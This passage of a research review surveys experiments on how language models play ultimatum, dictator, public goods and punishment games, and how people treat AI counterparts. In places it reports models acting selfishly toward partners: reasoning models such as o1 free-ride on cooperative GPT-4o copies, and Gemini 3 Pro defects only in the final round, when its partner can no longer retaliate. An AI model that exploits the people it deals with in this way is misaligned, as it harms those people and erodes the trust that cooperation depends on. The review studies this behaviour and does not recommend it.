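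Araujo and Uhlig estimated the models' losses by assuming that people accept any offer of at least 25 percent, so a perfect proposer would keep 75 percent. When playing for themselves against people, GPT-5 mini lost 60 percent of that amount, Mistral 65 percent, Gemma 80 percent and Llama 3.3 97 percent. Gemma mostly offered too little, while Llama 3.3 gave nearly everything away.

These losses are probably too high for the fairer offers. An offer of half counts as giving up a third of the possible payoff, since (75 − 50)/75 = 0.33. But real responders vary, and with Fehr and Schmidt's proportions, a proposer earns more by offering 50 (a payoff of 50) than by offering 25 (45 on average).

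Newer models may also have trouble with these differences between people. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly on predicting what people do in games and surveys. General-purpose models predicted the average response fairly well but underestimated how much people vary. This error can greatly reduce a proposer's earnings. The four groups in Fehr and Schmidt's table have minimum acceptable offers of 0, 25, 33.3 and 44.4 percent, which average about 22 when weighted by group size. An agent that thought everyone was average would offer 22, and only the 30 percent with no dislike of inequality would accept. It would earn 0.3 × 78 = 23.4 on average, compared with 60 for offering a third.

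### Models with and without reasoning

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers use reinforcement learning to improve this reasoning. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared three such models with similar models that answer directly, made by the same companies. Each model played each of six one-shot games 100 times.

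In the public goods game, each of four players contributed everything or nothing, and the group shared double the total. Two of the games let the model pay to fine someone who had failed to cooperate, either with the model itself (second-party punishment) or with another player (third-party punishment). The table shows the results for the models from OpenAI and Google.

| Game | GPT-4o | o1 (reasoning) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Flash Thinking (reasoning) |
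|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator: share given | 49.6% | 42.0% | 47.3% | 29.7% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | 95% | 16% | 96% | 3% |
| Public goods: contributed | 96% | 20% | 100% | 2% |
| Ultimatum: smallest share accepted | 10.0% | 6.8% | 9.2% | 7.6% |
| Second-party punishment: fined | 13% | 4% | 100% | 74% |
| Third-party punishment: fined | 98% | 59% | 100% | 81% |

The reasoning models cooperated less and punished less, though o1's lower minimum acceptable offer in the ultimatum game could be due to chance. DeepSeek's models only partly fit this pattern. The reasoning model R1 gave 27.6 percent in the dictator game, compared with 48.8 percent for V3, and never contributed to the public good, while V3 did so 23 percent of the time. But R1 punished more than V3 in the ultimatum and third-party punishment games.

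*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also reports that reasoning models free-ride in a public goods game where players can choose between institutions with and without sanctions. Li and Shirado show that free-riding lowers a group's earnings over ten rounds. Groups of four copies of GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four copies of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, but each additional copy of o1 lowered the group's earnings.

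GPT-4o's choices do not fit Fehr and Schmidt's model. Rearranging their formula for the smallest acceptable share s gives α = s/(1 − 2s), where α is the weight on being behind, so a minimum of 10 percent implies an α of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. Giving half as a dictator requires β, the weight on being ahead, to be above 0.5. GPT-4o therefore plays as if being ahead were at least four times as bad as being behind, whereas Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

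GPT-4o also fined people far more often for failing another player than for failing GPT-4o itself. Resentment would produce the opposite result. Perhaps third-party punishment more closely resembles a question about right and wrong, which GPT-4o has learned to answer by condemning the offender.

### Punishing on someone else's behalf

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, studied third-party punishment in more detail, with 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults and the same number of simulated participants for each of four models. In each trial, one player divided 30 points with another. The participant had 10 points and could pay a set number of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The 60 trials covered every combination of six splits, from 15/15 to 20/10, and ten prices, from 0 to 9 points.

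People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the price of punishing rose. The models' punishment rates depended mainly on whether the split was equal. They jumped between 15/15 and 16/14, then stayed high and roughly level up to 20/10. All four models punished more than people did. The estimates imply that o3-mini would punish about 92 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 98 percent, in cases where a person would punish half the time.

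The price of punishing influenced the models less than it influenced people. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more, and the price had little effect on DeepSeek-V3. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to price and came closest to people overall. Each also punished less than the non-reasoning model from the same company. For DeepSeek, Li and Shirado found the reverse, although the two teams used different versions of the game.

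Some of the severity came from asking participants to rate how they felt before each decision. A second experiment showed that this question made both people and models punish more. The simulated participants also had personas that copied the age, gender and psychological test scores of real participants. People gave up very little money, as nine points were worth 0.09 yuan, or about one US cent. Even so, the price affected people's decisions more than it affected the models' decisions.

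Language models also reproduce some effects of an audience. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), simulated people punished 16 percentage points less often in private than in public. The paper treats this difference as the share of punishment motivated by reputation. But the models had no reputation at stake, so they may have been imitating how people write about being watched.

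### Fines on contributors

Few studies have tested language models for antisocial punishment. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, used the rules of the 16-city study to test six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Allowing fines lowered last-round contributions for every size, by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens. In the human experiments Teo uses for comparison, allowing fines raised contributions by about 12 tokens.

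Three of the models fined players more when they contributed more. For each extra token a player contributed, punishment rose by 0.62 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.54 in the 7-billion model and 0.41 in the 14-billion model. No human population in the 16-city study did this. Even in Muscat and Riyadh, people fined contributors and free-riders about equally.

Revenge, the best-supported motive in people, does not explain these fines, because the punishment a model received in one round had almost no correlation with the punishment it gave in the next. The pattern itself is also uncertain. It disappeared at 3 billion parameters and reversed at 32 billion, where low contributors received more punishment. It was also reversed in the first round at 7 billion. In addition, the software recorded a zero whenever it could not read a model's answer. Teo calls for a replication before anyone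 draws firm conclusions.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found a similar failure of punishment in a wider range of open-weight models. The option to fine significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models where the comparison was possible, and contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on fines. The median spending was 2.5 points per agent per round. Each point spent removes three from its target, so an agent in a group spending at that rate spends 2.5 points and loses 7.5 to fines on average, which together are half of its 20-point endowment. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, never fined anyone, and their contributions did not change.

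### Playing as someone from another society

Some researchers have tried to make one model play like people from different places. In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) used web searches to compile profiles of six small-scale societies and gave them to GPT-3.5. As in the field experiments, the model played more selfishly as a member of the Machiguenga or Tsimané, who cooperate mainly within families, than as a member of the Aché, who share food widely.

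GPT-3.5 may have copied published results rather than worked out how a way of life affects bargaining. The experiments with these groups are well known, so descriptions of their results could have been in its training text or in the web pages behind the profiles. The Yanomami are a better test because there were no earlier results to copy. In that role, GPT-3.5 made fairly selfish offers but often rejected low ones. Only an experiment with real Yanomami could check whether they would do the same.

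Results also vary with the language of the prompt. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation in a public goods game fell faster with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones. This difference may not be cultural, because translation can also change what a prompt says. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) also found large differences between languages, but reports that its Arabic and Chinese prompts stated the player's objective differently from the others.

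### Recognizing a famous game

A model that refuses an offer of 20 out of 100 points may be reacting to the offer or repeating what it has read about ultimatum games. Bin Tareaf distinguished these possibilities by giving responders 40 points, instead of nothing, for rejecting an offer. A responder who wants the most points should refuse offers below 40 and accept those above it. He showed each model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50, under both sets of rules.

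Only one of the 12 models, a small version of DeepSeek R1, put its threshold in the right place. It was also the only reasoning model. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, even though refusing would have earned it 40. Its threshold was close to a third of the total, similar to those reported in experiments with people. Under the ordinary rules, it had shown no threshold. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including offers of 10.

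These models are fairly small, and larger ones may calculate better. But the test shows why a human-like rejection rate is weak evidence. A model that has memorized a threshold may play very badly when the rules differ from those of the textbook game.

The same problem affects tests of emotion. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) steered models towards sadness or disgust, and most of the models then rejected more ultimatum offers, as people do in such moods. The paper notes that the models' training data probably describe the human findings.

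### Small changes in the prompt

Bin Tareaf also varied details that should not matter. Listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points. This makes it risky to draw conclusions from a single prompt.

Two of the larger studies report very different cooperation rates for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model cooperated in 96 percent of Li and Shirado's one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in repeated games, and Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated only 8.3 percent of the time. Uncooperative opponents cannot explain the difference, because its cooperation rate was at most 18.5 percent in every round, including the first. Something in the wording or set-up must have changed its play.

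Araujo and Uhlig warn that a model's stated reasons show how it justifies an offer, which may differ from how it arrived at the offer. Many models kept using the language of fairness even when a change in the stakes or the opponent moved them away from equal splits. The experiment by Liu and colleagues is more informative about what causes a model's choices because they changed the question about feelings and measured the effect on punishment. Their result shows only that the question affects punishment, not that the model has feelings that drive its decisions.

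### Does reward training make play less human?

Models that cooperate less sometimes play more like humans. People cooperate in about 37 percent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, according to the pooled figure that Affonso cites, and o1's 16 percent is closer to this than GPT-4o's 95 percent. In the data that Bin Tareaf uses, human dictators give 28 percent on average. DeepSeek-R1 gave 27.6 percent and Gemini's reasoning model gave 29.7 percent, while the models that answer directly gave almost half. As responders, however, the reasoning models from OpenAI and Google accepted even lower offers than their direct-answering counterparts, whose minimums were already far below the human minimum of about 24 percent.

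These comparisons do not isolate the effect of reward training. Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason in steps without training it further. With 15 steps, its contribution rate in the public goods game fell from 96 to 33 percent. In Bin Tareaf's test, asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step cut its cooperation by 99 percentage points. Much of the selfishness of reasoning models may therefore come from writing out an analysis of the game, which easily leads to the standard selfish answer.

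But reasoning does not always have this effect. In Affonso's repeated games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 percent of the time with built-in reasoning and 39.8 percent without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5 percent of the time with it and 28.5 percent without it. One possible explanation is that the models without built-in reasoning also wrote some text while deciding, so they may have reasoned as well.

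The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant seems to have the opposite effect. Teo compared versions of Qwen 2.5 before and after this training and found that the trained versions contributed more in the first round. Neither kind reproduced the later decline in human contributions, which fell by 0.91 tokens per round in the data he used. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size.

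Whether later models cooperate more or less than earlier ones varies by developer. In Affonso's tests, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. Among Google's models, it rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 71.5 percent. The strongest models played only against fixed programs, with one trial per condition, so small differences between their rates mean little.

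Models with similar averages can also behave differently. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth and last, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round, compared with the usual 10 to 20 percent for people.

Whether reward training makes language models play more or less like people seems to depend on what the developer rewards and how the model reasons when it plays. The data do not support a general rule that more of this training shifts play in either direction. A cleaner test would train some copies of one model to maximize their own game payoffs and others to give answers that people rate highly, then have all of them play with people for real money.

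## Experiments in which people face machines

Most experiments on fairness record how people treat one another. An agent that learns from this data to predict when people will reject an offer may still be wrong about its own partners, because people don't always treat a machine as they would a person.

### Offers from computers

*When social outcomes aren't fair* (Blount, 1995) first found the difference, using a very simple machine. Responders whose offers were chosen by a random device accepted unequal offers more often than responders whose offers came from a person.

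In *Money talks*, an experiment with 28 participants, every offer was either fair (half of the money) or unfair (20 percent). Participants rejected 34 percent of the offers from people and 18 percent of those from computers. These rates combine fair and unfair offers. Participants rejected only 5 percent of all fair offers, which implies that they rejected 58 to 68 percent of the unfair offers from people and 26 to 36 percent of those from computers.

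A 2003 brain-imaging study by Sanfey and colleagues found a similar pattern. According to Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Sanfey's team argued that a low offer from a computer is less insulting because a computer has no intentions. That explanation fits the mini-ultimatum games, in which responders accepted 8/2 splits more often when the proposer had no choice.

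However, a computer also has no use for money, so the responder may have nobody to envy or punish. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder who ignores the computer's earnings is never behind and accepts any positive offer. Blount's experiment is more informative about intentions because the rest of the money went to another participant even when the device had chosen the split.

Removing the proposer's choice doesn't always change rejection rates much. In *There's Something about a Fair Split*, people rejected 33.2 percent of 8/2 offers that the proposer had chosen and 30.5 percent of those that a computer had chosen for the proposer. In *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game*, which added a third player with no say, responders accepted 52 percent of offers from people and 53 percent of those from a computer. In *fairness is based on quality not just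 quantity*, some offers gave the responder the less desirable coins. Some people rejected these offers even when they came from a computer, though people rejected them more often when they came from a person.

### What people consider appropriate

Language models can now make offers on someone's behalf, and their offers may seem less mindless than a random draw. Niszczota and Antoniou studied what people consider appropriate in such cases, using Krupka and Weber's method of paying participants for guessing the most common rating. The four possible ratings ran from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate), spaced 0.67 apart.

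In the first experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated every way a dictator could divide £10. In the second, 1,505 people in the United States rated the rejection of each possible ultimatum offer. The table shows how much the average rating changed when a language model replaced a person.

| Amount for the other player, out of 10 | Model gives this as dictator | Person rejects this offer from a model | Model rejects this offer from a person |
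|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| 2 | −0.17 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| 4 | −0.21 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| 6 | −0.12 | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| 8 | −0.06 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| 10 | +0.07 | +0.17 | −0.01 |

People rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice for both kinds of dictator, but they rated the model lower for every gift from 0 to 7. A change of 0.2 is modest, equivalent to about 30 percent of participants lowering their rating by one step.

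Across all ultimatum offers, participants judged it more appropriate to reject a model's offer than a person's, but this result comes from offers of more than half the money, the only ones for which the difference was statistically significant. For low offers, the ratings were about the same for models and people. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people object when a model gives away too much of its user's money.

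Participants also considered it no less appropriate for a model to reject an offer than for a person. Niszczota and Antoniou had expected people to disapprove of machines enforcing fairness, since people tend to think of machines as tools. People may therefore not think an agent oversteps its role when it refuses low offers for its user.

These results differ from those of the older experiments, in which people were much more tolerant of low offers from computers. But the participants only judged rejections, and none had to give up an offer. A person may consider a rejection appropriate and still take the money. Krupka and Weber's ratings did predict how dictators behaved, but Niszczota and Antoniou note that earlier research found no clear norm for responders.

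### Choices in games with language models

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, studied actual choices. In their main experiment, 2,905 participants played five two-player games online. ChatGPT sometimes decided for the other player, who still received the earnings. The table shows the participants' own choices.

| Choice | Facing a person | Facing ChatGPT |
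|---|---|---|
| Average ultimatum offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Smallest offer accepted, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |
| Trusted the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Chose the most common option in a coordination game | 69% | 60% |

People demanded slightly more from ChatGPT than from a person, the opposite of the older pattern. The difference is statistically significant but only half a percent of the sum, so it would hardly change an agent's best offer.

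Participants also offered ChatGPT less, even though a real person would receive the money. Some may have expected it to accept low offers, and it did accept lower ones than people do. But participants also said they cared less about equality when an AI made the other player's decision.

In the coordination game, both players earned more if they picked the same planet from a list of five, so less concern for fairness can't explain the result. People probably found it harder to guess what ChatGPT would pick than what another person would. Dvorak and colleagues found that participants who considered AI decisions hard to predict made choices that lowered payoffs more. Part of the reaction to machines may therefore come from a convention mismatch, as in Diplomacy.

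*Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* (Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, 2025) found a clearer reversal in a 21-round ultimatum game, where people rejected low offers from an AI more often than from a person. With so many rounds, some may have rejected low offers to get better ones later, much as people reject more offers when they know they are training an AI. Participants were also less likely to reject offers of more than half when they came from the AI, the opposite of what one would expect from the appropriateness ratings.

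In the bargaining experiment by Fu and colleagues, with 78 participants, the average opening offer was 41.7 out of 100 to a person and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. When the responder was a person, these were the acceptance rates for opening offers below half:

| Proposer | Offers accepted |
|---|---|
| Person | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4, with earnings that go to nobody | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4, with earnings that may go to another participant | 97.6% |

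GPT-5.4 nearly always offered 40, so the experiment provides little evidence of how responders treat offers of 10 or 20. Responders could also make a counteroffer after rejecting, so rejecting was less costly than in the ultimatum game.

Fu and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Erlei and others in which many responders preferred a human opponent to a machine, even when this cost them money. An agent could therefore lose partners before it makes an offer.

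### Taking advantage of cooperative machines

People also treat a generous machine differently from a generous person. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with nearly 2,000 people. In the trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player could then choose 70 points each, or 100 for herself and nothing for the first player.

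When a person had passed them the decision, 75 percent of second players chose the equal split, but only 34 percent did when an AI had passed it. Yet 83 percent had predicted that the AI would cooperate, compared with 79 percent for a person.

This difference could make a cooperative agent's strategy unprofitable. If the agent learned from games between people, it would expect 0.75 × 70 = 52.5 points from letting the second player decide. At the rate for AI partners, it would earn 0.34 × 70 = 23.8 on average, less than the 30 it would get by ending the game.

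Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also fell, from 49 percent with a person to 36 percent with an AI. But in a stag hunt, where a player who expects cooperation earns most by cooperating, the rates were 86 and 80 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. People seem to have exploited the AI to earn more money. If they had mainly wanted to beat it, they should have given up some money in the stag hunt to finish ahead.

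In another game, people who had exploited a kind partner felt much less guilty if the partner was an AI. This resembles a lower β, the aversion to being ahead, toward machines. We can't tell from this result whether α, the aversion to being behind that leads to rejections, would also fall.

Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) report that both rewards and punishments help people cooperate with partners they assume to be machines (*Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*).

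### Japan and the United States

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai et al., 2025) repeated the trust game and prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans from the original experiments. The Japanese participants cooperated with AI agents about as much as with people. They also felt similarly about exploiting either kind of partner, whereas the Americans felt bad only about exploiting people.

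The researchers had predicted that people in both countries would exploit the AI. People in Japan may be more inclined to see machines as similar to humans, which might explain the result, but surveys of attitudes towards robots give mixed results. With only two countries, the experiment can't rule out other national differences, or differences between the online labour markets that supplied the participants. About 69 percent of the Japanese sample were men, and the sample's average age was 45.

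Earlier research had found that people cooperate with one another about as much in both countries, so data from games between people would not have revealed this difference. These results also do not show whether Japanese responders would punish an unfair machine as they would an unfair person, since neither game allowed punishment.

### Whether people know they face a machine

Dvorak and colleagues had some participants play without knowing whether ChatGPT or a person was making the other player's decisions. They expected others to use ChatGPT often, yet they played much as they would with a person. Forecasts based on human play may therefore work while people are unsure whether an agent is a machine, but fail once they know.

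But disclosure does not always reduce cooperation. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), people knew from the start whether their partners were machines, met a new partner in each of ten rounds and exchanged messages before choosing whether to cooperate. They cooperated with fair agents about as much as with people, but less with selfish agents. They also cooperated less with agents that always cooperated, which fits Karpus and colleagues' finding that people take advantage of partners they can rely on to be kind.

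### Whether a person earns the machine's money

Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis reviewed more than 160 studies of cooperation with machines and found that the studies differed drastically in what happened to the machine's earnings and what participants knew about it. Their own experiment, *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, varied these conditions with 1,198 people. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, people were almost twice as willing to share with a machine in a dictator game if another person would receive its earnings as if they had no information about the earnings.

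Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, adding a beneficiary should increase rejections, because the responder then has someone to envy. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, it reduced them, perhaps because the beneficiary was a bystander who had not chosen the offer.

People might react differently if the beneficiary had told the machine to bargain hard, or had used it as an excuse for a selfish choice. However, an institution that earns money through an AI may get little sympathy. Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented, and they still exploited the AI in the trust game.

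### Whether the machine seems to have intentions

People may treat a language model's low offer as deliberate, or blame the person who let the model decide. Dvorak and colleagues found no significant difference between how generous people were to partners who had chosen to use ChatGPT and how generous they were to partners who had been randomly assigned to have it decide for them. This is evidence against the idea that people resent the decision to delegate, at least in these games.

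People also seem to blame machines less than humans for unfairness, even when the outcome is the same. *AI-induced indifference* reports four experiments with 2,425 participants in total. People who had received an unfair share from an AI were later less likely to pay to punish an unfair person than people who had received one from a human. An agent that treats people unfairly could therefore weaken the punishment that supports cooperation among them, even if nobody punishes the agent.

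The older and recent experiments differ in more than how intelligent the machine appears. In the recent ones, the machine often acts for a real person, and in some the players meet repeatedly, so we can't tell how much of the change in rejections comes from language models seeming to have intentions.

### What this means for an agent's offers

Data from games between people can overstate or understate how much people will punish an agent. Suppose an agent can offer 20 or 50 out of 100 and knows only how people respond to one another. At the acceptance rates implied by *Money talks*, offering 20 earns 26 to 34 on average and offering 50 earns 45 to 50, so the agent offers 50. But if people treat it like the computers in that experiment, offering 20 would earn 51 to 59. The agent's regret is then between 1 and 14 per game.

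The opposite mistake would cost the agent more. An agent that learned from responses to computers would offer 20. If its partners treated it like a person, it would earn 11 to 24 less than if it had offered 50. The loss would be larger if they rejected its low offers even more often than a person's, as in the 21-round game.

A developer would therefore need data from people in the countries where the agent will be used, who face the agent itself and know as much as its future partners will about who receives its earnings.

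## Paired games that separate expecting punishment from valuing fairness

An agent may offer people half the money because it predicts that they will reject a smaller offer, or because it dislikes getting more than they do. In an ordinary ultimatum game, both reasons can lead to the same offer. They lead to different offers only when the situation changes, for example when the responder cannot refuse or does not know how much money there is. Researchers therefore compare offers in pairs of games that differ in one such respect.

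### Two agents that make the same offer

Suppose two agents each have 100 to divide and know how likely people are to accept each offer. One, the forecaster, cares only about its own payoff. The other dislikes inequality, with a β of 0.6, which is high enough that it would give half even as a dictator.

An experimenter can weaken the threat of rejection by letting both players keep a fraction δ of the proposed amounts after a rejection. If people accept an offer of x with probability p, the forecaster earns an average of

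(100 − x)·(p + (1 − p)·δ).

At δ = 0, this is the ordinary ultimatum game. At δ = 1, rejection changes nothing, so the proposer is in effect a dictator. The table shows the forecaster's average earnings for invented acceptance rates.

| Offer | Chance that people accept | Rejection destroys everything (δ = 0) | Rejection destroys half (δ = 0.5) | Rejection destroys a fifth (δ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
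| 1 | 5% | 5.0 | 52.0 | 80.2 |
| 10 | 10% | 9.0 | 49.5 | 73.8 |
| 20 | 30% | 24.0 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| 30 | 50% | 35.0 | 52.5 | 63.0 |
| 40 | 80% | 48.0 | 54.0 | 57.6 |
| 50 | 100% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Hiding the real sum from responders also separates the two agents. Suppose the real sum is 200, but responders believe it is 100. They accept offers up to 50 at the same rates as before and always accept higher offers. The forecaster earns 150 by offering 50 and an average of 0.8 × 160 = 128 by offering 40, so it still offers 50. The agent that dislikes inequality offers 100, half of the real sum.

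| Situation | Forecaster offers | Agent with β = 0.6 offers |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | 50 | 50 |
| Rejection destroys half | 40 | 50 |
| Rejection destroys a fifth | 1 | 50 |
| Dictator game | 0 | 50 |
| Ultimatum game with a hidden sum of 200 | 50 | 100 |

### When rejection loses its force

People's offers also fall when responders cannot reject them. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, compared ultimatum and dictator games and concluded that fairness alone cannot explain ultimatum offers. The average ultimatum offer in their experiment was $4.67 out of $10, according to Croson (1996), in *Information in Ultimatum Games*. Dictators gave about 20 percent on average, according to Bicchieri (2005), in *A taste for fairness*. The average offer was therefore less than half as large when responders could not reject it.

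*Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998) reports that 79 percent of Forsythe and colleagues' dictators with $10 still gave something and 20 percent gave half. In Fehr and Schmidt's table, 40 percent of people have a β above 0.5, and their model predicts that these people will give half, which is twice as many as did. Even the gifts dictators did make may not show a stable taste for equality, since many dictators stop giving when they have an excuse.

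Bolton and colleagues also describe a comparison in which proposers chose between splitting $4 equally and taking most of it, which left the responder between $0.20 and $1.80. In the ultimatum version, 30 percent of the last five rounds ended with the responder accepting the unequal split. In the impunity version, where a rejection cost only the responder money, all of the last five rounds ended that way, so no proposer in those rounds split the money equally. The 30 percent figure understates how often proposers tried to take more, because it excludes the unequal offers that responders rejected.

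Nobody shared in the impunity game, although most of Forsythe and colleagues' dictators did. One difference is that the impunity proposers played ten rounds and the dictators only one. Bolton and colleagues found in a further experiment that dictators decide how much to give from the whole session's money, not game by game. A single round can therefore be a poor guide to how much a person, or an agent with similar habits, will share overall.

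Suleiman (1996), in *Expectations and Fairness in a Modified Ultimatum Game*, varied δ and found that offers, responses and beliefs all changed systematically with it. Purely selfish players would behave the same way at every δ below 1, and proposers with a fixed β above 0.5 would always offer half, so neither model explains why offers changed.

The change in responses is also a problem for Fehr and Schmidt's formula. If accepting an offer is worth u to a responder, rejecting it is worth δu, so she should reject whenever u is negative, whatever δ is. The forecaster in the example relied on this prediction when it used the same acceptance rates in every column. With real people, it would have to measure acceptance rates again for each δ.

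### When responders can't see the whole sum

Proposers who want to share equally should offer the same amount whether or not the responder knows the sum. Croson had students divide $10 and found an average offer of $4.50 when responders knew the sum and $3.57 when they did not.

Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, studied a similar situation with 374 people trading as buyers and sellers. Buyers proposed a price for a good that was worth either 70 or 90 to them. When sellers could not see the buyer's value, buyers with a value of 90 offered about 6.8 units less than when sellers could see it, and their offers were close to those of buyers with a value of 70. Among buyers who knew the seller's costs, hiding the buyer's value from sellers raised the buyers' share of the available surplus from 49.2 to 54.9 percent, with no increase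 in rejections. Sellers overestimated how often a low price came from a buyer with the lower value.

Güth, Huck and Ockenfels (1996), in *Two-level ultimatum bargaining with incomplete information*, ran a three-player game in which proposers had either a large or a small sum to share with two others, who did not know which it was. Most proposers with the large sum offered the others two-thirds of the small sum, as a fair proposer would have done if the sum had been small.

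The effect of hiding information also depends on which part of the split responders can see. *Experimental Results on Ultimatum Games with Incomplete Information* (Mitzkewitz and Nagel, 1993) compared a game in which proposers named the responder's amount with one in which they named their own. People behaved quite differently in the two games, although game theory predicts very similar outcomes.

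Kagel, Kim and Moser (1996), in *Fairness in Ultimatum Games with Asymmetric Information and Asymmetric Payoffs*, hid the value of the chips being divided from some players. In the version Bicchieri reports, each chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so splitting the money equally meant giving the responder 75 of the 100 chips. When only proposers knew this, they offered about 47 chips, and responders rejected 8 percent of offers. When both players knew, proposers offered an average of 54 chips in the first three rounds, and responders rejected 52 percent of these offers. By the tenth round, the average offer had risen to 64 chips.

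Bicchieri shows that some of the proposers who offered half the chips could have had a real dislike of inequality, rather than only wanting to look fair. Giving away a chip costs the proposer 3 and gains the responder 1, which narrows the lead by 4, so it is worthwhile only if β is above 0.75. A proposer with a β of 0.6 would share equally in an ordinary dictator game but would not give 75 chips here. A hidden-value game can therefore miss a moderate dislike of inequality that the hidden sum in the earlier example would reveal.

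Hiding the sum from responders also doesn't separate fear of rejection from a wish to look fair, because both lead proposers to offer half of what the responder thinks there is. A dictator game with an audience can separate the two motives, since a dictator has no rejection to fear but may still care what others think. Together, these experiments show that much, though not necessarily all, of the fairness in ultimatum offers is strategic.

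### Ten language models in both games

Polachek and colleagues gave ten language models the same pair of games, using five sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees. Each model answered 150 times in each condition. The researchers adapted the wording from the experiment in Northeast India, including the advice that the smallest offer would earn the proposer the most. The table averages their results over the five sums.

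| Model | Ultimatum offer | Dictator gift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 22% | 49% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5% | 35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 7% |

The first five models offered more in the ultimatum game, as people do, although GPT-3.5 Turbo did the reverse at the largest sum. The other five mostly gave more as dictators, when nobody could reject the split. (The version codes in the appendix suggest that the models listed as GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were really GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.)

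Polachek and colleagues conclude that the last five models failed to distinguish a game with rejection from one without it. But the ultimatum prompt also included a long explanation of why a responder who wanted money should accept any positive offer, which the dictator prompt did not need. A model that relied on this explanation would predict no rejections and might therefore offer less in the ultimatum game. Repeating the instruction to respond as a human raised Kimi K1.5's ultimatum offers by about 30 percentage points, so its low offers were not due to an inability to make higher ones.

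DeepSeek-R1 comes closest to making fair offers only when it expects unfair ones to be rejected. It gave almost nothing as a dictator, and in its written reasoning for the ultimatum game it weighed how little it could offer without being refused. In one example it recalled that people often reject less than 20 percent and settled on 5 rupees out of 20. Yet its most common offer was 1 rupee, and its average offer at that stake was 6 percent. The Indian villagers had offered 24 percent at the same stake, and responders still rejected many of their offers, so DeepSeek-R1 badly underestimated the risk of rejection even though it took that risk into account.

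If a model gives half in both games, we cannot tell whether it values equality or is ignoring the possibility of rejection. An agent with a β of 0.6 gives half in both, but so does one that has learned to answer every question about sharing money with "half". We could distinguish these agents by pairing them with responders who openly refuse anything below 60. An agent that dislikes inequality and understands rejection would offer 60 if its α were 0.5, because it would value the deal at 40 − 0.5 × 20 = 30 and a rejected offer at 0. An agent that ignores rejection would still offer 50 and get nothing.

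We can conclude even less from an experiment that uses only one of the games. Araujo and Uhlig, for example, tested models only in the ultimatum game, so we cannot tell from their results how much a model would give if the other player could not reject the offer.

### Is it enough to expect punishment?

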